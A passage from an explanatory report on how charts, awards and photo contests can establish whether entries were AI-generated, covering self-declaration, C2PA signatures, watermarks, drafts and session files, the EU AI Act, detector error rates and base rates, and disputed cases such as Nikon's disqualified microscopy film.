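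MusicRadar points out that the detector could also be wrong. SubmitHub says an outside party measured the detector's accuracy at 99.4%, and that about 11% of recent uploads scored at least 85% likely to be AI. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human-made songs. Out of 10,000 uploads, it would flag 1,100, about 54 of them by mistake. If 31% of the flagged artists denied using AI, that would be 341 people, and the 54 wrongly accused would be about a sixth of them. The estimate is rough because SubmitHub may have used a different cutoff for the 31%, but it suggests that false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the denials if the stated accuracy is right.

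The true rate of concealment could be higher or lower. The figure leaves out anyone who lied about a song that the detector failed to flag. SubmitHub's customers also had a particular reason to deny using AI, since admitting it kept their songs from curators who had opted out of AI music. SubmitHub no longer relies on the answer in the clearest cases. It now blocks songs that score 85% or more from being sent to curators, even if the submitter wrote the lyrics.

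Pirate, a company that runs rehearsal and recording studios, surveyed 1,141 musicians in Britain, the United States and Germany. Sound on Sound's *Over half of musicians would conceal the use of AI* reports that 53% said worries about how audiences would react would stop them declaring the tools they used. Only 25% had tried AI in their productions, so most were predicting how they would behave. They were also thinking about telling listeners, and might be more willing to tell a chart compiler in confidence. ARIA, for example, does not publish a list of the recordings it assesses.

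Some people admit using AI in public but not to the organizations whose rules would exclude their work. Sal Thomas of Chicago, who releases music as Valkyrae, told Indicator that he made it with Suno and mixed it himself. He also posted in an online group that his album was still for sale on Bandcamp after the site banned AI music. That post would have given Bandcamp better evidence than most charts, awards and platforms get.

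### Signed metadata

A gatekeeper that doubts a declaration can look for a provenance record in the file. The best-known standard for these comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Venable describes it as an open standard that can help to establish where digital content came from and how people edited it. It works in three steps:

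1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a list of statements about the file, such as when someone took the photograph or that AI generated the picture.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and adds this to the list.
3. It signs the list with a secret digital key. A certificate shows which company or device the key belongs to.

Anyone can later check the signature and recalculate the hash. If somebody has altered the picture or sound since the signing, the new hash will not match the original. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed list that refers to the old one, which builds a history of the work.

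Apple already runs a simpler check on the music it receives. Record companies send a checksum, a kind of hash, with each recording, and Apple rejects the whole delivery if the checksum it calculates doesn't match. A match shows that the file arrived intact. C2PA adds a signature that identifies who vouches for the file's history.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key made those statements and that the file has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. Even accurate statements can mislead, as when a camera signs its photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Signing equipment can also be faulty. In 2025 a photographer found that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign an image it had not taken, and used this to get an AI-generated picture signed. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued,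 including those of honest photographers.

A missing record proves little about how a work was made. Most older cameras and many of the programs that musicians use never add one. Taking a screenshot or saving a file in another format often removes the record. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video, with its C2PA data attached, to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see it.

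That was only one video, too few to give a precise survival rate, but a gatekeeper that relies on evidence from social media should expect most of that evidence to be missing. Streaming services also convert recordings into their own formats, so a chart compiler is unlikely to find a signed record in the version that listeners hear. A prize organiser has a better chance of finding one by asking entrants for the original file before it is published.

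### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the sound, picture or text itself, so it can survive even if the metadata is lost. Google's SynthID, one of the most widely used, makes small changes to pictures and audio that people are not supposed to notice but that Google's software can recognise.

Text is harder to mark because changing even one letter may be visible. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several plausible candidates. SynthID uses a secret key to score the candidates and slightly favours the high-scoring ones. A long passage will then contain more high-scoring words than chance would explain, although no single choice reveals the mark. Google acknowledges that the mark becomes much weaker if someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text. A few lines of lyrics may also be too short to test.

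A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool processed at least part of the work, but it doesn't show how much. Google also adds its SynthID watermark to photographs that people have altered with a generative tool in Google Photos, so it could appear on a real photograph in which AI replaced only part of the sky. A contest that allows minor retouching would have to compare the picture with the original.

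A negative watermark test shows only that one company's software did not find its own mark. 404 Media reports that the song generators Suno and Udio both add inaudible watermarks, so a chart compiler would need a way to read each of these and the watermarks of every other generator. People who run an openly available model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermark off.

Evidence on how well audio watermarks survive is mixed. Google says its SynthID watermark can still be read after MP3 compression, added noise or a change of speed, which covers much of what happens to a song in ordinary distribution. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine methods developed by other researchers against 22 kinds of distortion and attack, and found that none survived them all. The study shows what a determined person could do,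 but it doesn't measure how many songs lose their watermarks by accident. Most people who upload AI-generated music probably don't try to remove a watermark, but those with a chart place at stake have more reason to.

A watermark also doesn't carry over when people learn an AI-generated song and record it from scratch. This suits ARIA, which cares about who performs, but it would be a serious gap for a songwriting award.

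### Drafts, raw files and separate tracks

Most disputes will therefore depend on evidence that creators have kept. InterSpace Distribution advises musicians to save separate recording tracks, dated project files, takes and performer credits in case ARIA questions a song.

Rejected takes are much stronger evidence than separate tracks for the voice, drums and guitar. Separate tracks used to be good evidence of a recording session, but Suno can now export a generated song that way too. A folder with 30 attempts at the same verse, including wrong notes, coughs and talk between takes, would be tedious to fake. It would show that somebody sang the song, although a musician could still have replaced the voice with an AI-generated one in the final version.

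Photographers can often provide raw files, which contain the data from a camera's sensor before it is processed into a finished picture. World Press Photo, a press photography competition, asks for original camera files before it confirms winners, so that judges can compare them with the entry and see what the photographer changed. Frames taken just before and after the winning picture also help, because a forger would have to invent a consistent sequence. But a raw file, like a C2PA signature, can be genuine even if the camera photographed an AI-generated image on a screen.

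Writers can use drafts to show how they made a work. A few finished drafts prove little, since a chatbot can produce a rougher version of a story on request. A document history that shows weeks of small changes is stronger evidence, though a cheat could type out generated text and revise it slowly. File dates are weak evidence on their own because anyone can change a computer's clock. An old email to a friend with a draft attached is harder to fake, since the friend and the email company have copies.

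Questions about the work, like those the Commonwealth prize's organisers asked, can make this evidence more useful. A writer who can explain why a character disappeared between two drafts gives the organisers evidence that the files alone can't. But some writers are bad at talking about their work, and a confident liar may answer convincingly.

Missing drafts or takes are weak evidence of AI use. Many phones don't save raw files unless the owner changes a setting, and producers delete old sessions to free up space. A musician who finished an album in 2024 had no reason to prepare for a rule that ARIA introduced in 2026. Charts, awards and platforms can reduce this problem by telling people before they start work what evidence they may be asked for. The Harbour Prize, for example, could announce in January that shortlisted writers will need dated drafts in September.

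Artists may also object to who sees their evidence. Under ARIA's code, every member of ARIA's chart committee receives the material about a disputed song. An independent singer may dislike sending unfinished recordings to people who work for competing labels, even in confidence. An outside engineer could instead examine the files and report only whether a person sang the lead vocal.

### What the EU's rules add

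The European Union's AI Act now requires some of these marks. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, though EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market a few more months to comply with the marking duty. Two of the article's duties matter most for charts and prizes.

Companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter what the user put in, are exempt.

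The other duty falls on people and organisations that use AI professionally. They must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the work is evidently artistic or fictional, they need only disclose the AI material in a way that doesn't spoil it. AI-generated text needs a disclosure only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and even then not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

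Companies can use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content to show that they meet these duties. Its layered marking is useful because a watermark may remain after someone strips the signed metadata. Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act gives charts and prizes more files marked as AI-generated, but it doesn't set a threshold for eligibility or require musicians to tell a chart compiler anything. The deepfake duty would probably cover a song that imitates Madonna's voice, but is less likely to cover an invented singer like Jacub, whose voice need not resemble anyone's. The disclosure duty wouldn't normally cover a short story written by a chatbot, because fiction doesn't inform the public in the Act's sense.

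The exemption for editing also makes the law narrower than some eligibility rules. An AI tool that corrects a writer's grammar may not have to mark its output, yet the Bath Novel Awards exclude work that AI has edited. The law would not help a gatekeeper enforce a rule that strict.

Gatekeepers can still use the marks by requiring entrants to submit files with any metadata and watermarks intact and treating deliberate removal as a breach. They would need to allow for accidents, since ordinary software often removes metadata without telling the user. For example, a photographer could lose the signed record by exporting a picture at the size the contest asked for.

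## What detectors can and cannot establish

If a musician denies using AI and has kept no takes, the finished recording may be the only evidence left. A detector gives the recording a score, and whoever runs the software chooses the threshold above which a recording is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-made works wrongly flagged, but also lets more AI-generated work through. A company's claim of a low false positive rate therefore means little unless it also publishes how much AI-generated work its detector misses.

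### How a music generator leaves a trace

Most music generators have two main parts. One composes in a compressed code, and the other, the decoder, turns that code into sound. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) tried to detect the decoder, regardless of the music. They took 25,000 tracks from an open music archive, compressed each one and rebuilt it with nine different decoder settings. Because the originals and copies had the same tunes, performances and file quality, software trained to tell them apart could not rely on a shortcut such as genre. The best detector was right 99.8% of the time. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete generator that uses one of the same decoders.

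A second Deezer paper, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), explains why this works. A decoder has to expand a short code into tens of thousands of numbers per second of sound, and it usually does this in several layers:

1. A layer inserts zeros between the numbers it receives. If it expands them fourfold, the sequence 3, 5, 4 becomes 3, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 4.
2. A small filter blends neighbouring numbers to fill the gaps.
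3. The next layer does the same to the result.

A sound's spectrum is the pattern of its energy across low and high frequencies. Inserting zeros at regular intervals repeats this spectrum at higher frequencies. The spectrum usually has a strong peak at zero frequency, so each repetition adds a small peak at a predictable frequency. The filters are too simple to remove all of these peaks.

If a layer receives *f* numbers per second and expands them *k* times, the peaks fall at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on, up to half of *kf*. Encodec, a widely used open decoder, has four layers that expand the code 8, 5, 4 and 2 times, or 320 times in all. To produce 48,000 numbers per second, it must receive 150 per second. The peaks therefore fall every 150 hertz from 0 to 24,000 hertz, for a total of 161.

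The researchers trained another decoder four times, varying the training music or the random starting point, and the peaks stayed in the same places. The peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on its training music. Unlike a watermark, they aren't added deliberately, so a redesign can move or remove them even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything.

Finding the peaks takes little computing. The researchers averaged each track's spectrum to blur out the melody, subtracted the background and fed the rest into a simple statistical formula. Deezer's head of research told TechRadar that the company "didn't actually need a big AI" for this. In the 2025 test, the formula correctly identified 99.97% of human-made tracks and caught every track from the versions of Suno and Udio it was trained on. It also caught nearly every track from two older versions of Suno, but only 39.83% of tracks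 from another version of Udio, perhaps because Udio had changed its decoder.

Ordinary audio processing can also lower accuracy. When Afchar and colleagues tried several common kinds, the detector missed many more AI tracks but wrongly flagged hardly any more human ones. It appears to detect only the traces it has learned and to class everything else as human. A low score therefore doesn't show that people made a track. The researchers compare maintaining a detector to maintaining antivirus software, which needs continual updates.

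Deezer's tool covers the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and the company can add others once it has examples, according to Wendel. Another approach is to train a detector only on human-made music and flag whatever doesn't resemble it. Han, Wang and Gui (2026) found in *MusicDET* that this worked better than conventional detectors on unfamiliar generators. But it could also flag a musician who sounds unlike anyone else.

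### Human music that a detector hasn't met

A detector can do very well in one test and badly in another. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks, including the output of ten generators. They trained nine of the detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best five scored between 99.5% and 99.8%, where the score is the average of the share of AI tracks they caught and the share of human tracks they correctly passed as human.

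The researchers then tried the trained detectors on 8,672 tracks uploaded to an archive before 2010, when these generators did not exist. One of the five best detectors wrongly flagged about 20% of them, and the other four flagged more than 40%. Deezer's published method wrongly flagged the fewest, about 6%. It had also missed many tracks from generators left out of its training, so it may just flag fewer tracks overall.

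Two commercial products, tested on a smaller sample, made opposite mistakes. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of AI-generated tracks, but only 1.4% of its flags were wrong. Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of human-made tracks. At that rate, a chart compiler that bought Resemble AI because it was advertised as an AI detector would wrongly accuse most of the musicians who had made their own tracks.

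*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) also found that the false positive rate depends on the music. Deezer's published method wrongly flagged 2% of human recordings from the open archive but 21% of a group from the web that Oh had chosen as hard cases. That group was drawn from only 73 tracks, and Oh was comparing the method with Oh's own detector. The published code also differs from the tool Deezer uses on its service, so neither study gives the error rate of Deezer's actual labels. Even so, a compiler shouldn't rely on a single advertised figure when the rate can change tenfold between two collections of human music.

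### Songs with human and AI parts

Most detectors are trained on tracks that are either entirely human-made or entirely generated, but chart rules have to cover mixtures of the two. Another team at Deezer, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), tested such mixtures in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*. They took 150 songs with separate vocals and accompaniment, passed one part through a decoder to imitate AI generation, and mixed it with the untouched other part. The table shows how many of the mixtures an ordinary detector classed as fully AI-generated.

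| Mixture | AI part 12 decibels quieter | Original balance | AI part 12 decibels louder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI vocals, human accompaniment | 12% | 55% | 89% |
| Human vocals, AI accompaniment | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The difference is probably because the detector examines high frequencies, where percussion is usually stronger than the voice. An AI lead vocal alone makes a song ineligible for ARIA's charts, but the detector missed nearly half of the songs that had one when they were played at their original balance. The detector might also flag an eligible song just for its drum track, since ARIA permits AI drum machines, although the study didn't test drums alone.

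Rigaud and colleagues used software to separate the voice from the accompaniment, then tested each part. Their detector flagged 94.7% of the human voices taken from songs with AI accompaniment, because separation spread traces of AI into both parts. A method that also considered how loud each part was reduced this to 26.2%. They warn that their system produces many false positives and should allow recourse, especially where a mistake could cost an artist money.

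The mixtures were simulated and had only two parts, while a real recording may have dozens. Songs made with commercial generators could give different results.

### What text detectors measure

Text detectors rely on word choice, because a story has no audio for a decoder to leave traces in. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since chatbots tend to choose likely words. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds can misclassify a person's plain or formulaic prose as a chatbot's.

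The threshold can matter as much as the method. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces results for GLTR, a detector that relies on predictability. It wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75, and 0.05% at 0.95. A prize organiser who assumed that a score above 0.5 meant "probably AI" would have accused nearly every human writer. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged no human texts at 0.5, so the same score can mean different things in two programs.

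Even a percentage score can be unclear. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the writer used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. Because the Harbour Prize allows AI to correct spelling, only the first would come close to showing a breach of its rule.

Early detectors often mistook the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. According to Schnell, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023 on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both the detectors and the language models have changed.

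*Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. Some detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of the documents as AI-generated, while others flagged nearly all of them. Those based on word statistics did worst. A good detector can therefore avoid falsely flagging non-native speakers' work, but an organiser can't assume that every current product does.

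Detectors can perform worse in smaller languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated and tended to give human writing higher AI scores than machine writing. When the researchers set other detectors' thresholds using human-written Kazakh texts, false positive rates stayed between 0.6% and 1.4%, but the detectors missed much of the machine writing. A prize that accepts stories in several languages would need to check its detector in each one.

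### Light editing and strict bans

The better commercial detectors are good at telling a person's writing from a chatbot's. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before ChatGPT and found very low false positive rates for the label "AI". The rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, which suggest that a person and AI both contributed. For GPTZero, counting mixed labels and accepting less confident results raised the rate about tenfold.

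A prize that bans every AI sentence has to rely on a detector's mixed label, which is the less reliable result, while a prize that excludes only wholly AI-written stories can ignore that label.

Detectors have more trouble with human writing that a language model has lightly edited. Two studies ran the same two commercial detectors on such text.

| Human writing after light AI editing | Flagged by GPTZero | Flagged by Pangram |
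|---|---:|---:|
| Texts with extremely minor edits, 2025 study | 65% | 43% |
| Academic abstracts from 2013–2015, 2026 study | 38% | 64% |
| Academic abstracts from 2023–2025, 2026 study | 49% | 80% |

The first row comes from *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) and the others from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). GPTZero flagged more of the edited texts in the earlier study and Pangram more in the later one, so neither is consistently stricter. The last row is less certain because some writers of recent abstracts may have used AI before the researchers did.

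Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rule. The Bath Novel Awards exclude writing that AI has edited, so a flag on an AI-edited chapter would be correct. The Caine Prize allows grammar checkers, so a flag on a story corrected with one could lead the organisers to accuse an eligible writer. In either case, the organisers could not tell from the detector's score whether AI had moved a comma or rewritten a paragraph.

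A detector's accuracy on academic abstracts and application essays is also a poor guide to its accuracy on fiction, because abstracts follow a formula and a short story may be odd on purpose. Kudan's novel would be an especially unfair test because it has passages meant to sound like a machine.

### Images

The same kind of layer that leaves a trace in generated music can leave a faint checkerboard pattern in generated images. Researchers studied this effect in pictures before Deezer's team used it to detect songs. Other image detectors learn from examples of photographs and generated pictures. As with music detectors, they are less accurate on processed files and on output from new generators.

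Photography contests, like charts, have difficulty with work that is partly AI-generated. If AI filled in one corner of a real photograph, nearly all of the picture came from a camera. A single detector score for the whole image doesn't show judges which part AI made.

### How well people do

Listeners don't seem to be a good alternative to music detectors. The best-known figure is that 97% failed Deezer's blind test, but this may understate their ability. Wendel reported that 9,000 adults listened to three tracks in October 2025 and had to identify any that were fully AI-generated. All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The one human-made track came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

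*97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* points out that anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks counted as failing. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants did, which suggests that these particular tracks misled them. Three tracks are too few to show how well people recognise AI music in general.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used a better test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They played 308 people pairs of songs, each with one by an independent musician and one made with Suno and posted online. When listeners picked one song as AI-generated, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, which was no better than guessing, and 66% of the time if the songs were similar. In more than a third of all answers, listeners said that both songs or neither came from AI, which was always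 wrong.

People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music, so the producers who suspected Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" may have had an advantage over ordinary listeners. But Scientific American noted that a more advanced version of Suno was available by the time the study appeared. Listeners today may therefore do worse.

Experienced readers have done much better with text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were AI-generated. A majority vote among five readers who often used chatbots for writing misjudged only one article and beat most of the software tested. The readers noticed vocabulary typical of AI text, but also more complex features that are hard for software to assess.

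A prize could assemble a panel like this for its shortlist, and the readers could explain their suspicions, unlike a detector that gives only a score. The result depended on five people voting, so it is weaker evidence that a single judge would be accurate. The AI articles came from models that are now old, and fiction may be harder to judge. A test of 300 articles is also too small to show whether such a panel would wrongly accuse one honest writer in 200 or one in 2,000.

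People can also mistake human work for AI-generated work. A jury gave Miles Astray's real photograph of a flamingo a prize in an AI category, believing it was generated.

### Why the same flag can mean different things

The chance that a flag is correct depends on the base rate, the share of AI-generated works among those checked. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 works with a detector that catches 99% of AI-generated works and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones. If 100 of the works (1%) are AI-generated, the detector catches 99 of them but also flags 99 of the 9,900 human-made works, so half of its flags are wrong. If half of the works are AI-generated, it catches 4,950 and wrongly flags 50, so 99% of its flags are correct.

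The share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of works that are AI-generated, *t* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. The table also shows results for a false positive rate of 5.6%, the rate of Deezer's published method on the older recordings in MUSEBENCH.

| AI-generated works in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags at 1% | Share of flags correct | False flags at 5.6% | Share of flags correct |
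|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% | 554 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% | 504 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% | 280 | 95% |

A streaming service that checks new uploads is close to the bottom row. At Deezer's April 2026 volumes, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be right in nearly 99% of its flags, but it would still wrongly flag about 950 tracks a day, or nearly 350,000 a year. At the 0.03% rate from Deezer's 2025 experiment, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 a year. That may be acceptable if each flag leads to a label that a musician can easily contest, but it would be much harder to defend if each flag led to automatic deletion.

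AI-generated music gets a small share of plays, so the base rate among songs on a main chart is probably closer to the top row. When Billboard uses Deezer's detector on its charts, a flag is therefore weaker evidence than the same flag on one of 500 songs that an unknown account uploaded in one morning.

A prize shortlist has few entries, but each mistake is serious. If all ten writers on the Harbour Prize's shortlist are honest, a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 9.6% chance of flagging at least one of them. At a 5% rate, the chance is 40%. The organisers also can't look up what share of entries is AI-generated, because entrants who break a ban have reason to hide it. If about one shortlisted story in 100 is AI-generated, at most about half of the flags from the detector with the 1% rate would be correct.

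Running a second detector helps less than it seems to, because detectors often make the same mistakes, and a writing style that triggers a false flag from one may well trigger one from another. In the 2023 test of non-native writers, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If each had independently flagged 61.3% of the essays, only about three would have been flagged by all seven.

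Organisers can measure a detector's false positive rate on their own material by testing works from before the generators existed, as the admissions study did. The Harbour Prize could run its detector on stories from 2015 to 2021, provided the library still has them and the writers agree. If it checks 300 and the detector flags none, the organisers can be fairly confident that the rate for such stories is below 1%. A chart compiler could do the same with old recordings in each genre. These tests wouldn't show how many AI-generated works the detector misses.

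### Why a score cannot settle "substantially human made"

Even a detector that never made a mistake would leave most chart disputes unresolved, because it detects something other than what the rule covers. In Deezer's first experiment, every "synthetic" track was an ordinary archive recording that the researchers had only passed through a decoder. The software therefore learned to recognise the decoder, regardless of who had sung or played.

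Detectors may flag music that people performed and software then processed. If AI changes a singer's recorded vocal into another voice, the result may carry a decoder's trace even though a person sang every note. Restoration could cause similar problems. Rigaud and colleagues note that the program they used to separate voices from accompaniment has layers like those in a generator and may add traces of its own, though these did not seem to disturb their results. ARIA treats that kind of separation as a minor technical use, so a high score on a restored tape might not indicate whether it is eligible.

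A detector's score also doesn't measure how much AI contributed to a song. Afchar and colleagues warn against reading their detector's output as a "percentage of AI content". A score of 0.9, for example, doesn't mean that AI made 90% of the song. A chart compiler would therefore have no basis for treating 0.5 as the boundary of "substantially human made".

As Canfield objected, an audio detector also cannot establish who wrote a song. If a band records a song written by a chatbot, the recording has no decoder trace for the detector to find. ARIA can tolerate this gap because it mainly asks who sang and played, but the detector's score would be almost useless for deciding eligibility for a songwriting award.

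The licensing test in IFPI's principles is even harder to apply with a detector. A detector can sometimes suggest which generator made a track, because different designs leave peaks at different frequencies. But *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* found that these frequencies don't depend on the music used in training. Two companies could train the same decoder design, one on licensed recordings and the other on unlicensed copies, and produce songs with matching peaks. Even if a detector correctly identified Suno as the generator, a chart compiler would still have to decide whether Suno counted as authorised.

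Oh states that music benchmarks test whether a track is fully generated and do not establish authorship, copyright status or intent. A high score from a detector that has done well on similar recordings is a good reason to ask a musician for the session files.

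## Deciding a disputed case

Suspicion about a work often starts after an organiser announces the result, when thousands of people look closely at something only a few judges had seen. The organiser then has to decide whether to investigate, what to ask the entrant for and how certain it needs to be, while strangers argue about the entrant online. Nikon had to make these decisions in public in the autumn of 2026.

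### Nikon's winning film

Small World in Motion is Nikon's annual contest for films taken through a microscope, with a first prize of $3,000. According to Nikon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company picks four or five outside judges, and its own staff attend the judging mainly to check that entries follow the rules. The 2026 winner was Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in China. In a headline, Nikon described his film as showing airway cilia in a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD), a rare disease. Cilia are tiny hairs that move to clear mucus from the lungs, and in people with PCD they often move abnormally. News organisations around the world showed the film from 16 September.

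Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed PCD for 20 years and works at the University of Leicester, wrote on LinkedIn that AI had generated the film. Within two days other experts were asking what it showed. Mill, Manion, Dixon and colleagues (2026) later set out the biological objections in their *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*:

- Airway cells are narrow at the base, where the nucleus sits, and broad at the top, where the cilia grow. The cells in the film had a different shape.
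- Real airway cilia are about 6–7 micrometres long, slightly shorter than the nucleus. In the film they looked ten times longer than the apparent nuclei.
- Those apparent nuclei were blue, so viewers would assume that a standard laboratory dye had stained them.
- The film had no scale bar until Nikon added one on 24 September.

A University of Florida scientist noticed structures that "pop in and out of existence", according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title after scientists spot telltale signs* (2026), and a doctoral student reported an AI watermark in the source image. The Taiwanese news report *Nikon攝影首獎爆造假爭議* (SETN, 2026) identified the watermark as Google's SynthID. The watermark was weaker evidence than the unstable structures, because it would also appear if a Google tool had only been used to colour a genuine recording.

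In a LinkedIn post that he later deleted, Xu wrote that he had used AI to make features in greyscale microscope images easier to see, and that it had not generated the cilia or their movement. Nikon agreed at first. *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* (Khedkar, 2026), a report for The Scientist, quoted the company's view that he had used AI "as a tool for enhancement of microscopy-generated source data", which the rules allowed.

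Nikon seems to have read the contest's rule, "AI generated videos are not permitted", as a ban on films that AI had made from scratch. But Xu had also said publicly that the regions beneath the cilia were "rendered". Mill and colleagues accepted false colour and other processing, and drew the line between "transforming what was recorded and generating what was not". Under their test, invented cells would make the film ineligible even if a microscope had recorded every movement of the cilia. Nikon could have decided the case on that point without establishing how much of the rest came from AI.

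After more criticism, Nikon changed the caption to call the film a rendition, and by 1 October it was "carefully re-reviewing" the entry, according to TechRadar's *Nikon says it's 'carefully re-reviewing' prize-winning microscope video amid AI allegations*. On 8 October Pleasantine Mill (2026), in *Please sign and share*, invited other scientists to sign the open letter. She planned to send it on 13 October, but Nikon ruled on the 9th.

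Nikon announced that the film "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI" and moved the other finalists up, so a film of a roundworm and a single-celled organism took first place. It added that nobody should read the decision as a judgment of Xu's "professional reputation, scientific contributions, or intent". *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026) reports that Xu had cooperated with the inquiry and believed he was within the rules. Nikon's statement was fair to him, since it had little basis for accusing him of cheating over a use of AI that it had itself defended.

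Nikon did not explain in its announcement whether it had learned something new about the film or had changed its reading of the rule. A spokesperson told The Scientist that the company could not discuss the details of its checks. A scientist who wants to enter a greyscale recording coloured with AI next year therefore can't tell from this case whether that is allowed. Nikon has promised to revisit its rules.

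### A written procedure

An organiser can settle most of these points before anyone complains. The Harbour Prize, the imaginary library competition, might publish this procedure with its rule on AI.

| Question | The Harbour Prize's procedure |
|---|---|
| What starts an inquiry? | A specific reason that the writer can answer. A detector score leads only to a request for drafts. |
| Who has to prove what? | The writer must supply the drafts that the rules told them to keep. The panel must show that AI wrote part of the story. |
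| What evidence does the panel consider? | Dated drafts, notes and a conversation with the writer, who sees the complaint first and has 14 days to reply. |
| Who decides? | The prize manager and two writers who did not judge that year. |
| How sure must they be? | Before the award, AI use must be more likely than not. Afterwards, the evidence must be clear and convincing. |
| What does the library publish? | The result, the rule it applied, the kind of evidence it relied on and whether it found dishonesty. |
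| What are the sanctions? | Removal from the competition and, after the award, return of the money. A ban from future contests requires proof of a deliberate lie. |
| How can the writer appeal? | Within 28 days, to a solicitor with no tie to the library. |

The objections to Nikon's film were a good reason to open an inquiry because other people could check them. Xu could have answered the point about cell shape by producing the recording, whereas nobody can answer a complaint that a work just feels artificial. Who complains should matter much less. Record companies, for example, can ask ARIA to rule on a competitor's song as well as their own. A rival label has an obvious motive to complain about a hit, but it may also know who was in the studio.

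IFPI's standard for excluding a recording is "reason to believe" that it fails the eligibility rules. This is too weak for removing a song, because a musician's unusual voice could lead people to believe wrongly that the song was AI-generated. It would be a sensible test for requesting the session files.

The burden of proof is hard to divide fairly. The entrant usually has nearly all the evidence, so an organiser who had to prove AI use without the entrant's help would rarely succeed. But if entrants had to prove they used no AI, honest people with poor records would lose. A reasonable compromise is to require the entrant to produce records and the organiser to prove the breach, provided entrants know about the records in time to keep them. CAPA, the Canadian Association for Photographic Art, tells photographers to keep their original files and edit only copies. It may then ask likely winners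 for the untouched file and an account of how they edited it, including the programs they used. A missing original therefore counts against them more than it would against a photographer who was never told to keep one.

The panel still has to weigh the evidence it receives. LCE Group, whose photography competition has a written verification policy, acknowledges that no single method can establish an image's origin with absolute certainty. In Nikon's case, the greyscale recording might have shown that the cilia were real but not explained the cells beneath them, so comparing it with the finished film would have been more useful than confirming that it existed.

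### Before and after the announcement

Two photography contests removed suspected AI images in the spring of 2026, one before its final result and the other after. The camera maker Hasselblad had named 70 finalists for its Masters competition when people online questioned a picture in the street photography category. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026) reports that the company declined to make "any premature judgment" until it had checked the entry, and then disqualified it. Hasselblad had no prize to recover or winner to replace, but it had already published the finalists' names, so the accusation was public before it finished checking.

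The lens maker Tokina had already announced the overall winner of its 2025 photo contest when a Reddit user accused it of being fooled by an AI image. Tokina gave the prize to another photographer, apologised and promised "additional checkpoints" before future decisions. It explained publicly only that the work had violated the rules. PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026) found a SynthID watermark in the picture, which meant that a Google tool had either generated or significantly altered it. The photographer had also posted a video of what seems to be the same place, filmed around midday, but the winning picture showed a sunset, so he may have taken a real photograph and replaced the sky.

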